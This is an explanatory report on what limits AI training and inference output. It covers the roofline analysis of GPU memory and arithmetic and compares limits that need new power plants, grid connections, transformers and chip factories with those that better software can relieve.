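# Which limits on AI need new power plants and chip factories, and which can software relieve?

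## How electricity, chips and memory become AI output

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by doing very large amounts of arithmetic. A model usually consists of many billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in the simplest designs it uses every weight to calculate every token. The arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies install thousands of accelerators in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity and cooling.

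How much AI a company can train and run therefore depends on electricity, accelerators, the memory attached to them, and how well the software uses the hardware. Some shortages end only when somebody builds a power plant, a transmission line or a chip factory, which can take years and billions of dollars. Engineers can ease others on existing machines by rewriting a program or redesigning a model. Both kinds look the same to customers, who find too little computing to buy. Telling them apart requires knowing how the inputs combine to answer a request, since each request uses all of them.

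### From the power plant to the chip

A generator feeds electricity into the grid, which carries it at high voltage. A data centre draws on the grid through a connection with a fixed maximum load, and transformers at a substation lower the voltage. (Some data centres also generate power on site.) Inside the building, switchgear and battery-backed supplies distribute the current to racks of servers, where further converters reduce it to the roughly one volt at which chips work. Nearly all of this energy turns into heat, and cooling equipment uses more electricity to remove it. Spare capacity at one stage cannot make up for a shortage at another, so a new power plant on the grid cannot help a data centre whose grid connection is already full.

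The H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, remains the standard worked example in the technical literature, although Nvidia has since released the Blackwell and Rubin generations. The most powerful version of the H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to Nvidia's specification. A hundred thousand would draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting the ordinary processors, the network and the cooling. Published power figures often don't make clear how much of this equipment they include. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) lists confusion between chip power and whole-platform power among the common reasons why measurements from different papers are not comparable.

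An accelerator uses electricity to do arithmetic and to move data. Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on non-integer numbers. The rate is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and one TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. The data sit mostly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. HBM's capacity, in bytes, is how much data it can hold, and its bandwidth, in bytes per second, is how fast data can move between it and the arithmetic units. A chip can run short of either capacity or bandwidth while it has plenty of the other.

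The H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of HBM in five stacks. NVIDIA's white paper on the chip's architecture also lists 528 tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, and a 50-megabyte cache on the processor. The cache is much faster than HBM, but a 13 GB model is about 260 times the size of the cache, so the processor has to read the weights from HBM again each time the model runs.

Software controls this traffic through kernels, programs that each run one step of the model's computation on the accelerator. A kernel reads its inputs from memory, does the arithmetic and writes the result back. A model has dozens of layers, each with several kernels, and one pass through all the layers produces the next token of the answer.

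### Training, prefill and decode

An accelerator does two jobs for a language model, training and inference. Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts each next token in a body of text, and software calculates how every weight contributed to the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Inference runs the trained model to answer requests, without changing the weights.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers then at Google DeepMind, estimates that training takes about 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the running averages that guide adjustments to them, and around 2,500 GB for intermediate results. Running the same model takes 26 GB for the weights, plus working data for each request. But because the whole training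 text is known in advance, the accelerator can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel, as an article in ACM Queue explains, and use each weight in many calculations every time it is loaded from memory.

Inference has this advantage for only part of the job. It proceeds in two phases:

- **Prefill** reads the prompt. All its tokens are available at the start, so one pass handles them together and yields the first token of the answer.
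- **Decode** produces the remaining tokens in sequence. Each token depends on the one before it, so every new token needs another pass through the model.

Between the phases sits the KV cache. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention relates each token to the earlier ones. For this purpose the model calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which all later tokens consult. It would be wasteful to calculate them afresh at each step, so prefill stores them in HBM and decode adds one entry per token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of the cache in 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each:

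KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The first 2 in the formula counts the key and the value, and the last is the two bytes that each number takes up. A key-value head is one of several parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. In Patel and Singh's table, which is based on this formula, Meta's LLaMA-2 7B has 13.4 GB of weights and a 2.1 GB cache for a text of about 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens the cache would reach 68.7 GB. The model wasn't designed for texts that long, but at that length its weights and a single user's cache would together exceed the memory of an 80 GB chip.

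### The roofline model

Suppose a kernel has to do a certain number of FLOP and move a certain number of bytes. It cannot finish before the chip has done the arithmetic, and it cannot finish before the data have arrived. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* builds the standard analysis from these two times:

arithmetic time = FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s

memory time = bytes ÷ memory bandwidth

If the chip overlaps the two perfectly, the kernel takes as long as the larger of them. If it cannot overlap them at all, the kernel takes their sum, which is at most twice as long. Dividing the kernel's FLOP by the larger time gives the best rate it can reach:

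attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The roofline model, published by Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson in 2009, is named for the shape of its graph. It plots the rate of computation a chip can attain against arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP done per byte moved to or from memory. The attainable rate equals intensity times memory bandwidth until it reaches the chip's peak, where the graph becomes flat. Kernels on the slope are memory-bound, and those on the flat part are compute-bound. The two parts meet where intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth, a ratio called the machine balance in the 2026 slides of ATPESC, a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory.

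The H100's corner is its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk that means "with sparsity", according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* (2026). That figure holds only for models whose zero weights follow a regular pattern that the chip can skip. Ordinary models get half, about 989 TFLOP/s. The memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second. Dividing 989 by 3.35 gives about 295, so a kernel must do at least 295 FLOP for each byte it moves before the H100's arithmetic, rather than its memory, limits its speed.

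The corner is at about 240 for the TPU v5e. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, it is 156, based on the 312 TFLOP/s and 2 terabytes per second that Singh and colleagues use. *Compression Trinity (2026)* describes the move from A100 to H100 as part of a trend in which arithmetic grows faster than bandwidth, so each new GPU needs a higher intensity to reach its peak. But the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, is an exception, and *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode (2026)* puts its corner at only 206.

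### One request on an H100

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) reports how fast Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, runs on an H100 with a single user and 2,048 tokens of text. The weights in the model's 28 layers take up about 13 GB at 16 bits per weight.

During decode, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. That is 2 FLOP for every 2 bytes read, an arithmetic intensity of 1 FLOP per byte, whereas the H100 needs 295 to reach its peak arithmetic rate. At peak rates, the arithmetic for one token would take about 13 microseconds, but reading the weights and the cache from HBM would take 3,930 microseconds, so the tensor cores would be idle most of the time.

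Prefill reads the same weights but applies each of them to all 2,048 tokens of the prompt. When a kernel multiplies B tokens by a matrix of D rows and F columns, its intensity in 16-bit arithmetic is

B × D × F ÷ (B × D + D × F + B × F)

which is close to B as long as B is small beside D and F. The largest matrices within the 28 layers of Qwen-2.5-7B measure 3,584 by 18,944, so their intensity comes to about 1,200, four times what the H100 needs. The whole prompt requires about 27 milliseconds of arithmetic, against roughly 7 milliseconds of memory traffic for the matrix multiplications. A prompt of much less than 300 tokens would fall on the memory-bound side, which is why prefill is usually, and not always, compute-bound. Training runs far beyond the corner: in an example from How To Scale Your Model, each of 128 GPUs processes about 16,000 tokens at a time.

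Serving many users together makes decode more efficient, because the chip can use each weight it loads for all of them. With B users, the intensity of the matrix multiplications rises to about B. But attention does not benefit, because every user has a separate KV cache. How To Scale Your Model shows that the intensity of attention in decode stays near 1 however many requests share the chip, while in prefill it grows to half the length of the prompt.

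The roofline gives a minimum time, and real systems can take much longer. Chen measured 14.83 milliseconds for each decoded token, nearly four times the minimum of 3.93. He attributes the gap to the time the server's ordinary processor takes to launch many small kernels, which the roofline leaves out. But in his own test, launch delays accounted for less than a third of the gap, so something else causes most of it. Exchanging data between chips adds similar delays. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a base delay of 30 microseconds for one common exchange among the GPUs of an H100 server, even when they exchange a single byte. That is more than twice the time needed for all the arithmetic in Qwen's next token.

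Utilisation is the share of an accelerator's peak arithmetic rate that goes to useful model work. For Chen's single user, it is about 0.09%, and it would be only 0.34% even if the memory delivered data at full speed. These are worst cases, because operators of large services group requests together. Even in compute-bound work, an H100 usually reaches only 80 to 85% of its stated peak, according to How To Scale Your Model. Monitoring tools often use "utilisation" to mean the share of time during which any kernel is running, which can be near 100% while the tensor cores do almost nothing.

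A chip with low utilisation can still use a lot of energy. Drawing the full 700 watts for 14.83 milliseconds would use about 10 joules for one token, which is an upper limit. Much of the energy in decode goes into moving data. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules to fetch 64 bits from memory outside the chip, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. These figures describe an older manufacturing process of about 45 nanometres, so they indicate only orders of magnitude. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not (2026)* reports that average power on two small devices, a laptop GPU and an embedded module, stayed constant whatever the input, while each decoded token took about ten times as long as each prompt token. If both phases draw similar power, each decoded token uses about ten times as much energy as each prompt token.

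### Binding limits

A binding limit, or bottleneck, is the input whose shortage sets total output at a given moment, so adding more of any other input helps little. The roofline is a small example. Singh and colleagues conclude from it that faster arithmetic does not speed up a memory-bound kernel, and that reducing memory traffic does not speed up a compute-bound one. Kernel fusion, which joins kernels so that intermediate results need not travel to HBM and back, and quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, both reduce the bytes moved, so they stand to help memory-bound work most.

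Relieving a binding limit raises output only until another limit takes over. Chen also ran Qwen-2.5-7B on an L4, a cheaper Nvidia GPU. The L4 reached about 80% of the speed its memory allowed, so memory was clearly its limit. The H100 has eleven times the bandwidth but was only about four times as fast. Because the H100 spent less time reading memory, launch delays and other overheads that hardly mattered on the L4 took up most of each step.

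How To Scale Your Model calculates theoretical limits for eight TPU v5e chips running LLaMA 2-13B for users who each have 8,192 tokens of text. One user can receive at most 201 tokens per second, because the chips must read all the weights for every token. Sixteen users can together receive up to 788, because each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. Their KV caches nearly fill the memory, so capacity becomes the limit. With twelve times the memory at the same bandwidth, the chips could serve 240 users, but total output would rise to only 964 tokens per second because the chips would spend almost all their time reading caches.

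The same logic holds for a whole data centre. Its output follows from a simple product:

tokens per second = accelerators running × peak FLOP/s × utilisation ÷ FLOP per token

A site can run only as many accelerators as it has installed and can power. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts and each accelerator, with its share of the server and cooling, needs 1.25 kilowatts. The site can power 80,000 accelerators. An owner with 60,000 would gain a great deal from installing more, but nothing from a larger grid connection. Beyond 80,000, additional accelerators can't run until the site gets more power.

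The reversal assumes that watts per chip and FLOP and bytes per token are fixed. They mostly are over a short period, but engineers can change them over a longer one, and the 80,000 chips may then produce more tokens on the same 100 megawatts. Which limit binds also depends on scale. On a single accelerator, it can change within one request, from arithmetic in prefill to memory in decode. For the owner of a data centre, it changes over months or years, as chips and new grid connections arrive at different times.

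## A test for sorting the limits

The 100-megawatt site in the example above can produce more tokens if its owner installs and powers more accelerators, or if its engineers get more tokens out of the ones already running. For compute-bound work, such as training or reading long prompts, output equals accelerators running × peak FLOP/s × utilisation ÷ FLOP per token, and the two approaches change different terms.

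Building raises the number of accelerators running, which is the number delivered or the number the site can power, whichever is smaller. It can also raise the peak rate if the owner replaces old chips with new ones. Software raises utilisation through better kernels and scheduling, and lowers the FLOP per token through redesigned models. It can also reach a higher peak rate on chips already installed, because many of them do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer bits. Epoch AI puts the H100's peak rate with 8-bit numbers at about twice its 16-bit rate.

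Chips can be delivered well before they are used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The last two figures are based on assumed delays, not a count of idle chips, so they don't show how many chips were waiting for electricity.

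Suppose the site runs 80,000 H100s, which read prompts for a model with 70 billion weights. Each token takes 2 FLOP per weight, or 140 billion FLOP. At 989 TFLOP/s per chip and a utilisation of 0.35, the site processes about 198 million tokens per second. Its engineers then raise utilisation to 0.50, switch to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak rate, and bring in a model that needs half as many FLOP per token. The gains multiply:

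(0.50 ÷ 0.35) × 2 × 2 ≈ 5.7

The same chips now process about 1.13 billion tokens per second. To match that by building alone, the owner would need about 457,000 H100s and, at 1.25 kilowatts each, 571 megawatts. The comparison is fair only if users find the answers as good as before, which engineers have to test for each model. Even then, the owner may not build less, because cheaper tokens attract more use.

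Each software term has its own limit. Utilisation cannot exceed 1, so a site that starts at 0.35 can gain at most 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9 times, from better utilisation. In practice the limit is nearer 2.4, because even compute-bound work on an H100 rarely exceeds 85% of the stated peak. The gain from shorter numbers ends at the shortest format the chip's circuits can multiply. Nobody knows the minimum FLOP per token, which depends on how good the answers have to be.

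For memory-bound work, such as decode with few users, the useful equation counts bytes instead of FLOP:

tokens per second = accelerators running × memory bandwidth × share of bandwidth achieved ÷ bytes moved per token

The total peak arithmetic speed of the world's chips can therefore be a misleading measure of how much text they can produce. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

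### When software speeds up only part of the work

Few changes to software reach everything a system does. A faster attention kernel, for instance, does nothing for the other kernels in the layer. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when a change makes a share p of the running time s times as fast:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

In the example, the doubled peak rate and the halved FLOP per token make matrix multiplications four times as fast. Suppose the multiplications take 80% of the running time once the engineers have improved utilisation. The speed-up is then 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2), or 2.5, and the total gain falls from 5.7 to about 3.6. Even infinitely fast matrix multiplications would give a speed-up of only 5. The other work took 20% of the time before and now takes half, so the engineers should look there next.

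A fall in utilisation is not by itself evidence of worse software. Here, measured utilisation would fall from 0.35 to about 0.31, although the site would produce 3.6 times as many tokens. The chips' peak rate has doubled and each token needs less arithmetic, so the remaining overheads waste a larger share of the chips' capacity.

### Epoch AI's four constraints

Training also depends on inputs that the equation leaves out. In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimated the largest training run that a single developer could carry out by 2030 under each of four constraints:

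| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency wall | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-4, would probably be feasible. Power would be the first limit and chip supply the second. The power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts of capacity. A run 5,000 times larger would need only about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts, because new chips would do four times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and training would last three times as long. Of these three changes, only the switch to 8-bit arithmetic can be made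 by software on chips already installed.

Data limits training because a larger model needs more text to learn from. A training run takes about 6 × parameters × tokens of computation, and the study assumed 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla rule. It estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters using roughly 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video would add to the supply. Developers can also have existing models write synthetic data, but the study estimated, speculatively, that generating a training set could take as much computation as training on it. In that case, a shortage of text would increase demand for chips and electricity.

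The latency wall is a limit on training speed that adding chips cannot remove. Training handles text in batches. Each batch has to pass through every layer forwards and then backwards, and update the weights before the next one starts. The study counted eight matrix multiplications in sequence per layer, each with at least 13.7 microseconds of delay, including 9.2 for exchanging results among the eight GPUs of a server. That makes about 110 microseconds per layer, so a model with 100 layers needs at least 11 milliseconds per batch on such servers, however many of them share the work. Developers can put more tokens in each batch, but beyond a "critical batch size" the extra tokens improve the model very little. Other remedies are larger servers, different network layouts, models with fewer layers and faster communication software. Meta claims that its version of Nvidia's communication library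 saves tens of microseconds.

The study's general conclusion has held up better than its projection of steadily larger training runs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that energy and chips are unlikely to stop growth before 2030, as long as investment continues, and projects that the largest runs that year will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. But Transformer (2025) reported, based on Epoch AI's estimates, that GPT-5 used less computation than its predecessor in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from general text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that training data will last until 2030, although human-written text might run out sooner.

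The ranking of power ahead of chips is now disputed. Ian Nieboer, an energy analyst, argues in *The Goal* that chips are the tighter limit today. If power were, he writes, unused GPUs would be piling up in warehouses and older, less efficient ones would be losing value. He has seen no such stockpiles, and customers are renewing contracts for old GPUs above the original rates. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* presents academics' view that the shortage is of reliable electricity at the right place and time. Both can be right, since Nieboer's price evidence is about the market as a whole. A market short of chips can still contain sites without power, which is mostly what the academics describe.

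### Other ways of dividing the limits

Epoch AI sorted its constraints by resource. *Solving AI's Bottlenecks*, by Waite, Bekele and Sivananthan, sorts by layer. The three work at In-Q-Tel, an investment organisation that serves US intelligence agencies. Their physical layer contains networking, power and cooling, and storage and memory, and their software layer contains the programs that coordinate work across chips and adapt it to the hardware. This is a close precedent for a two-way division, but it sorts the parts of a system rather than the remedies for a shortage. Memory falls in the physical layer, for example, although code can often relieve a shortage of memory bandwidth without new chips.

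*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (He, 2025) uses six layers, from the grid to the economics of the service, and three kinds of measure (physical, computational and economic). This scheme is better than a two-way division for tracing how a problem in one layer, such as poor cooling, raises costs in another, but it does not identify which problems need construction.

Two recent papers come closer to the output equation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the computing capacity that existing infrastructure can support with the capacity that a given AI capability requires. Developers can deploy the capability only if the supported capacity is at least as large as the required capacity. Construction raises the supported capacity, and algorithmic progress lowers the required capacity. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*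 (2026) similarly uses an efficiency term to relate physical resources to the computation that improves a model.

A calculator for a Stanford course assumes that total supply grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. With chip production growing by 45% a year, network speed by 35%, memory bandwidth by 28% and energy by 15%, it calculates that total supply grows by 15%. Its makers call it a "pedagogical toy". Growth rates alone cannot identify the limiting input, because that depends on how much of each input is available. A site with twice the power it needs can double its chips before electricity holds it back, however slowly its power supply grows. The calculator also has no term for software.

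The distinction between limits that require construction and limits that software can ease appears to have no standard source. The idea circulates informally, as in the title of Kahn's newsletter about electrical equipment, *The Bottleneck You Can't Code Your Way Out Of*.

### Five questions

Five questions sort most of the limits:

1. What does the cheapest relief consist of: equipment and buildings, or changed code and model design?
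2. How long does it take, from the decision until the relief is in use?
3. How large is the smallest useful unit?
4. Can the owner copy it across a whole fleet at little extra cost?
5. Where does the relief stop?

A limit is capital-heavy if relieving it mainly requires new physical capacity that is expensive, comes in large units or takes a long time to build. It is software-relievable if engineers can ease it on hardware that is already installed.

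The cheapest way to make up for low utilisation depends on how many GPUs a company has. A company with ten will usually do better to rent an eleventh than to hire a programmer to write faster kernels. For a company with a million, a 1% improvement is worth 10,000 GPUs, or $300 million at the $30,000 per H100 that Epoch AI assumed in 2024, which is a good reason to hire programmers.

Larger increases in computing take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying GPUs takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a very large power plant two to three. A major upgrade to a chip factory, or fab, takes about two years, and a new fab takes four to five. Overall, each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly a year to the wait. These are typical times, and some projects are faster. xAI, for example,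 built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) write in *AI+HW 2035* that AI models change within months and hardware over years.

Large units are risky as well as slow to build, because somebody has to commit money years before demand is certain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from the same few customers, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*. A kernel carries much less of this risk. Once it works, every identical chip with the same task can run it, although engineers often have to rewrite it for the next generation of chips.

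High cost and long waits do not always go together. New power supply costs much less than the chips it runs, but it can take far longer to arrive. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that an H100 needs 1,700 watts, including its share of the server and cooling. That much gas plant capacity cost about $1,500 at 2023 prices. Nieboer expects prices to approach $2.4 million per megawatt by 2027, which would raise the cost to about $4,100, still less than 14% of the price of the GPU. But a gas plant can take up to 80 months to enter operation, and Epoch AI estimates about 10 years for a transmission line.

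A cheap part can delay a data center that costs billions. If 80,000 H100s are waiting for one late transformer, GPUs worth $2.4 billion stand idle. The owner would pay several times the normal price for the transformer, but paying more shortens the wait only if a manufacturer has one to sell.

### Ten limits compared

The table applies the five questions to ten limits. Wafers are the silicon discs on which fabs make chips. The wait times for transmission lines and fabs come from Epoch AI, and the wait time for transformers comes from NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. The other entries are rough judgements based on how each limit works.

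| Limit | Cheapest relief | Wait | Smallest unit | Cheap to copy? | Where it stops | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | New lines and substations | About 10 years for a transmission line | One site | No | Capacity of the regional grid | Capital-heavy |
| Transformers | More transformers | 4–5 years | One transformer | No | Factory output | Capital-heavy, through delay more than cost |
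| Wafers | More machines in existing fabs | About 2 years; 4–5 for a new fab | One production line | No | Supply of chipmaking machines | Capital-heavy |
| HBM supply | More memory production; smaller models and caches | Years for factories, months for code | One production line, or one model | Code only | Factory output; loss of accuracy | Mixed |
| Memory bandwidth | Moving fewer bytes | Months | One kernel or model | Yes | Loss of accuracy, or arithmetic becomes the limit | Software-relievable |
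| Utilisation | Better kernels and scheduling | Months | One program | Yes | About 80–85% of peak | Software-relievable |
| Networking | Better communication software; more links | Months for code, longer for equipment | One program or link | Code only | Speed of the links | Mixed |
| Training data | Other media and synthetic data | Months | One dataset | Yes | Quality, and the computation needed | Mixed |
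| Latency wall | Larger batches, new network layouts | Months to years | One training run | Partly | Critical batch size | Mixed |
| Permits | Consent of authorities and residents | Months to years | One site | No | Refusal | Neither |

Memory appears twice because a shortage of HBM chips and a shortage of bandwidth call for different remedies. Only factories can produce more HBM, but software can stretch the supply, since storing a model's weights in half as many bits halves the space they need. An owner short of bandwidth can also buy H200s, though software might solve the problem more cheaply.

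A data centre that agrees to cut its demand at peak times may get a grid connection sooner, so even grid connections don't depend only on construction. How this limit is classed also varies by country. Rui Ma, an analyst who had toured China's AI centres, said that people there treated the availability of energy "as a given" (Fortune, 2025). A new power plant may not help a Chinese developer that already has ample electricity.

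A limit can also change class over time. At a utilisation of 0.35, a shortage of computing is partly a software problem. Once engineers have raised utilisation to 0.80, relieving the shortage requires more chips, unless they can use numbers with fewer bits or redesign the model. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues more generally that each layer of a system can make better use of the power, cooling and network beneath it but cannot exceed what they supply.

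Permits fit neither class. Nieboer puts raw land for data centres at $75,000 an acre and land with a working power supply at $1.67 million, and only 5% of the plots that enter the approval process reach that stage. Developers can pay for applications, lawyers and local benefits, but a council or regulator can still refuse the permit. A speaker in *14 Ways of Looking at AI* says polls show 70 to 90% of Americans are sceptical of AI, and he calls asking them to accept new power plants for it near their homes a political problem. More efficient software could make the project smaller or let the company run the work somewhere else, but it would not give the company permission to build on the site it wanted.

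## Electric power: generation, grid connections and equipment

A company with permission to build a data centre still needs power plants with spare output, lines that reach the site, and transformers to lower the voltage. Each has its own waiting list. Most of the evidence about them comes from the United States, where companies now request gigawatts (GW) of power. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

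### Spare energy on a full grid

Supply on a grid has to match demand from second to second, so planners size the system for the busiest hours of the year. During the rest, many power plants run below capacity or stand idle. A data centre runs day and night, and so adds its full load to the busiest hours too. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, reduce the room left for a new customer to one subtraction:

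headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserves

Accredited supply is the output planners can count on when the grid is short of power. It is less than the plants' maximum output.

Suppose a region has 115 GW of accredited supply, a peak demand of 100 GW and a required reserve of 15% of the peak. The region then has no headroom. If demand averages 60 GW, it has 55 GW to spare in an average hour. But the operator still has to turn away a 1 GW data centre that needs power at every hour, because that gigawatt would come out of the reserve when demand peaks.

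PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states, including Virginia, is already short of its reserve target for 2027/28. Its auction for that year secured about 134,500 MW of accredited supply, about 6,500 MW less than the target requires. The reserve margin is 14.4%, against a target of 20%.

New solar farms and batteries help less than their size suggests. Solar farms in one region produce at roughly the same hours, so once there are many of them, the risk of a shortage moves to the evening, when another solar farm adds nothing. Four-hour batteries cover shortages of up to four hours, so once a grid has enough of them, the remaining risk is of longer shortages. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US to add more than 20 GW of solar and more than 20 GW of batteries a year, but only about 15 GW of accredited supply from all sources together. They calculate that national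 headroom is near zero and will turn negative by 2027. Their employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, sells the model behind these figures, and outsiders cannot check it, but PJM's public auction result points the same way.

### Power plants and gas turbines

The usual way to add accredited supply is to build a gas plant. The most efficient kind, the combined-cycle plant, uses the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. In some regions, it takes four to six years from planning to operation. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, gas plants in general used to take about two years and now take at least four, because the wait for a turbine has grown from about 18 months to three or four years. The wait for the transformer that connects the generator to the grid has grown by as much. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US to add less than 10 GW of gas capacity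 a year in 2026 and 2027.

*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) traces the turbine shortage to the blades and cores, which have to withstand very high temperatures. The blades are made of single-crystal nickel alloys with rare metals such as rhenium and yttrium, and China restricts exports of yttrium. National Law Review's *How the Data Center Boom Is Squeezing Oilfield Services Companies* puts worldwide orders at 110 GW, against 60 to 70 GW of manufacturing capacity. GE Vernova, one of the three dominant makers, began 2025 with 46 GW on contract and ended it with 83 GW, about four years of work at the 20 GW a year it plans to build in 2026.

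Turbine prices have risen 195% since 2019 and will reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Nieboer expects a complete gas plant to cost $2,400 per kilowatt by then, so the turbine would be about a quarter of the total. A buyer can therefore pay far more for the turbine without ruining the project, and some do. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a resale market in delivery slots. In the clearest public case, the buyer paid 16% above the fixed price, or 46% with all costs included. Such a premium gets a buyer a turbine within a couple of years instead of about five. It moves that buyer ahead of others without increasing the total number of turbines.

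### Lines and queues

A large generator or data centre can destabilise the network around it, so engineers study each request to connect and decide whether it needs new lines. Power plants and data centres wait in separate queues. Among the minority of power plants that developers finish, the median time from application to operation is more than five years, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Of the projects that entered the queue by 2020, 60% in Texas and 76% in PJM never reached a connection agreement, National Law Review reports. Since 2020, PJM has also lost about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, largely because of refused permits, late equipment and failed financing.

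A data centre in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, according to *Bypassing the Grid* by Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives seven to ten years for several metropolitan areas. Demand already crowds the grid in these places, and connections elsewhere can be faster.

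Part of the wait for a grid connection comes from the number of requests. Requests used to cost little, so developers asked several utilities to supply the same project. Each extra request lengthened the studies for everyone else, which gave other developers a reason to file more. The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new data centres in March 2023. In mid-2024 it had 35 GW of requests, and the developers behind 68% of them didn't control any land to build on. It started signing again in July 2025, with a tariff that makes data centres pay for at least 85% of their requested capacity for 12 years. Changing a tariff requires no construction, so relieving this part of the limit doesn't take much capital.

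A transmission line can cross the land of hundreds of owners, each of whom may object, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think new long-distance lines will come too slowly to help before the 2030s. Utilities increasingly pass cost and risk to their customers. A draft contract in Texas would charge large users the full cost of their connection equipment, and in 2026 the data centre company Switch arranged a multi-billion-dollar letter of credit to back its obligations to utilities. Utilities often face no penalty for delays, however. Developers have been told they can have 500 MW in 2027, for example, then learned that it will arrive in 2029 because transformers and circuit breakers are not available sooner.

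### Transformers and switchgear

Published waits for transformers range from two and a half to five years. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie survey in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery, and those that connect power plants took 144 weeks. Bloomberg, as summarised by Zhou in *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*, reported waits of up to five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020. The 128-week average is about 29 months, which is within the pre-2020 range, so five years must describe the worst cases. A project that orders a common type may wait half as long.

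A shortage of one part can delay an entire transformer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report quoted delivery times of three to five years for the bushings of a tap changer, the device that adjusts a transformer's voltage. New factories take two to three years to open. Hitachi Energy announced one in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and expects to start running it in 2028. Imports have filled part of the gap, with US purchases of high-power transformers from China rising from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025. Most critical switchgear, the equipment that routes current and cuts it off in a fault, takes over a year to arrive.

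Manufacturers give their production slots to customers who pay in advance, which favours large companies. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell Microsoft the electricity they will produce. Smaller developers can rarely risk ordering equipment before they have a contract to sell the power.

### How many data centres are late

In March 2026 Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, estimated that 30 to 50% of the data centre capacity due worldwide that year would not be ready by the end of the year. It had tracked 777 data centres of more than 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 GW, were due in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, and a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline Climate also took into account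 that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was late. Latitude Media (2026) adds that a quarter of the projects due in 2026 had not disclosed where their power would come from.

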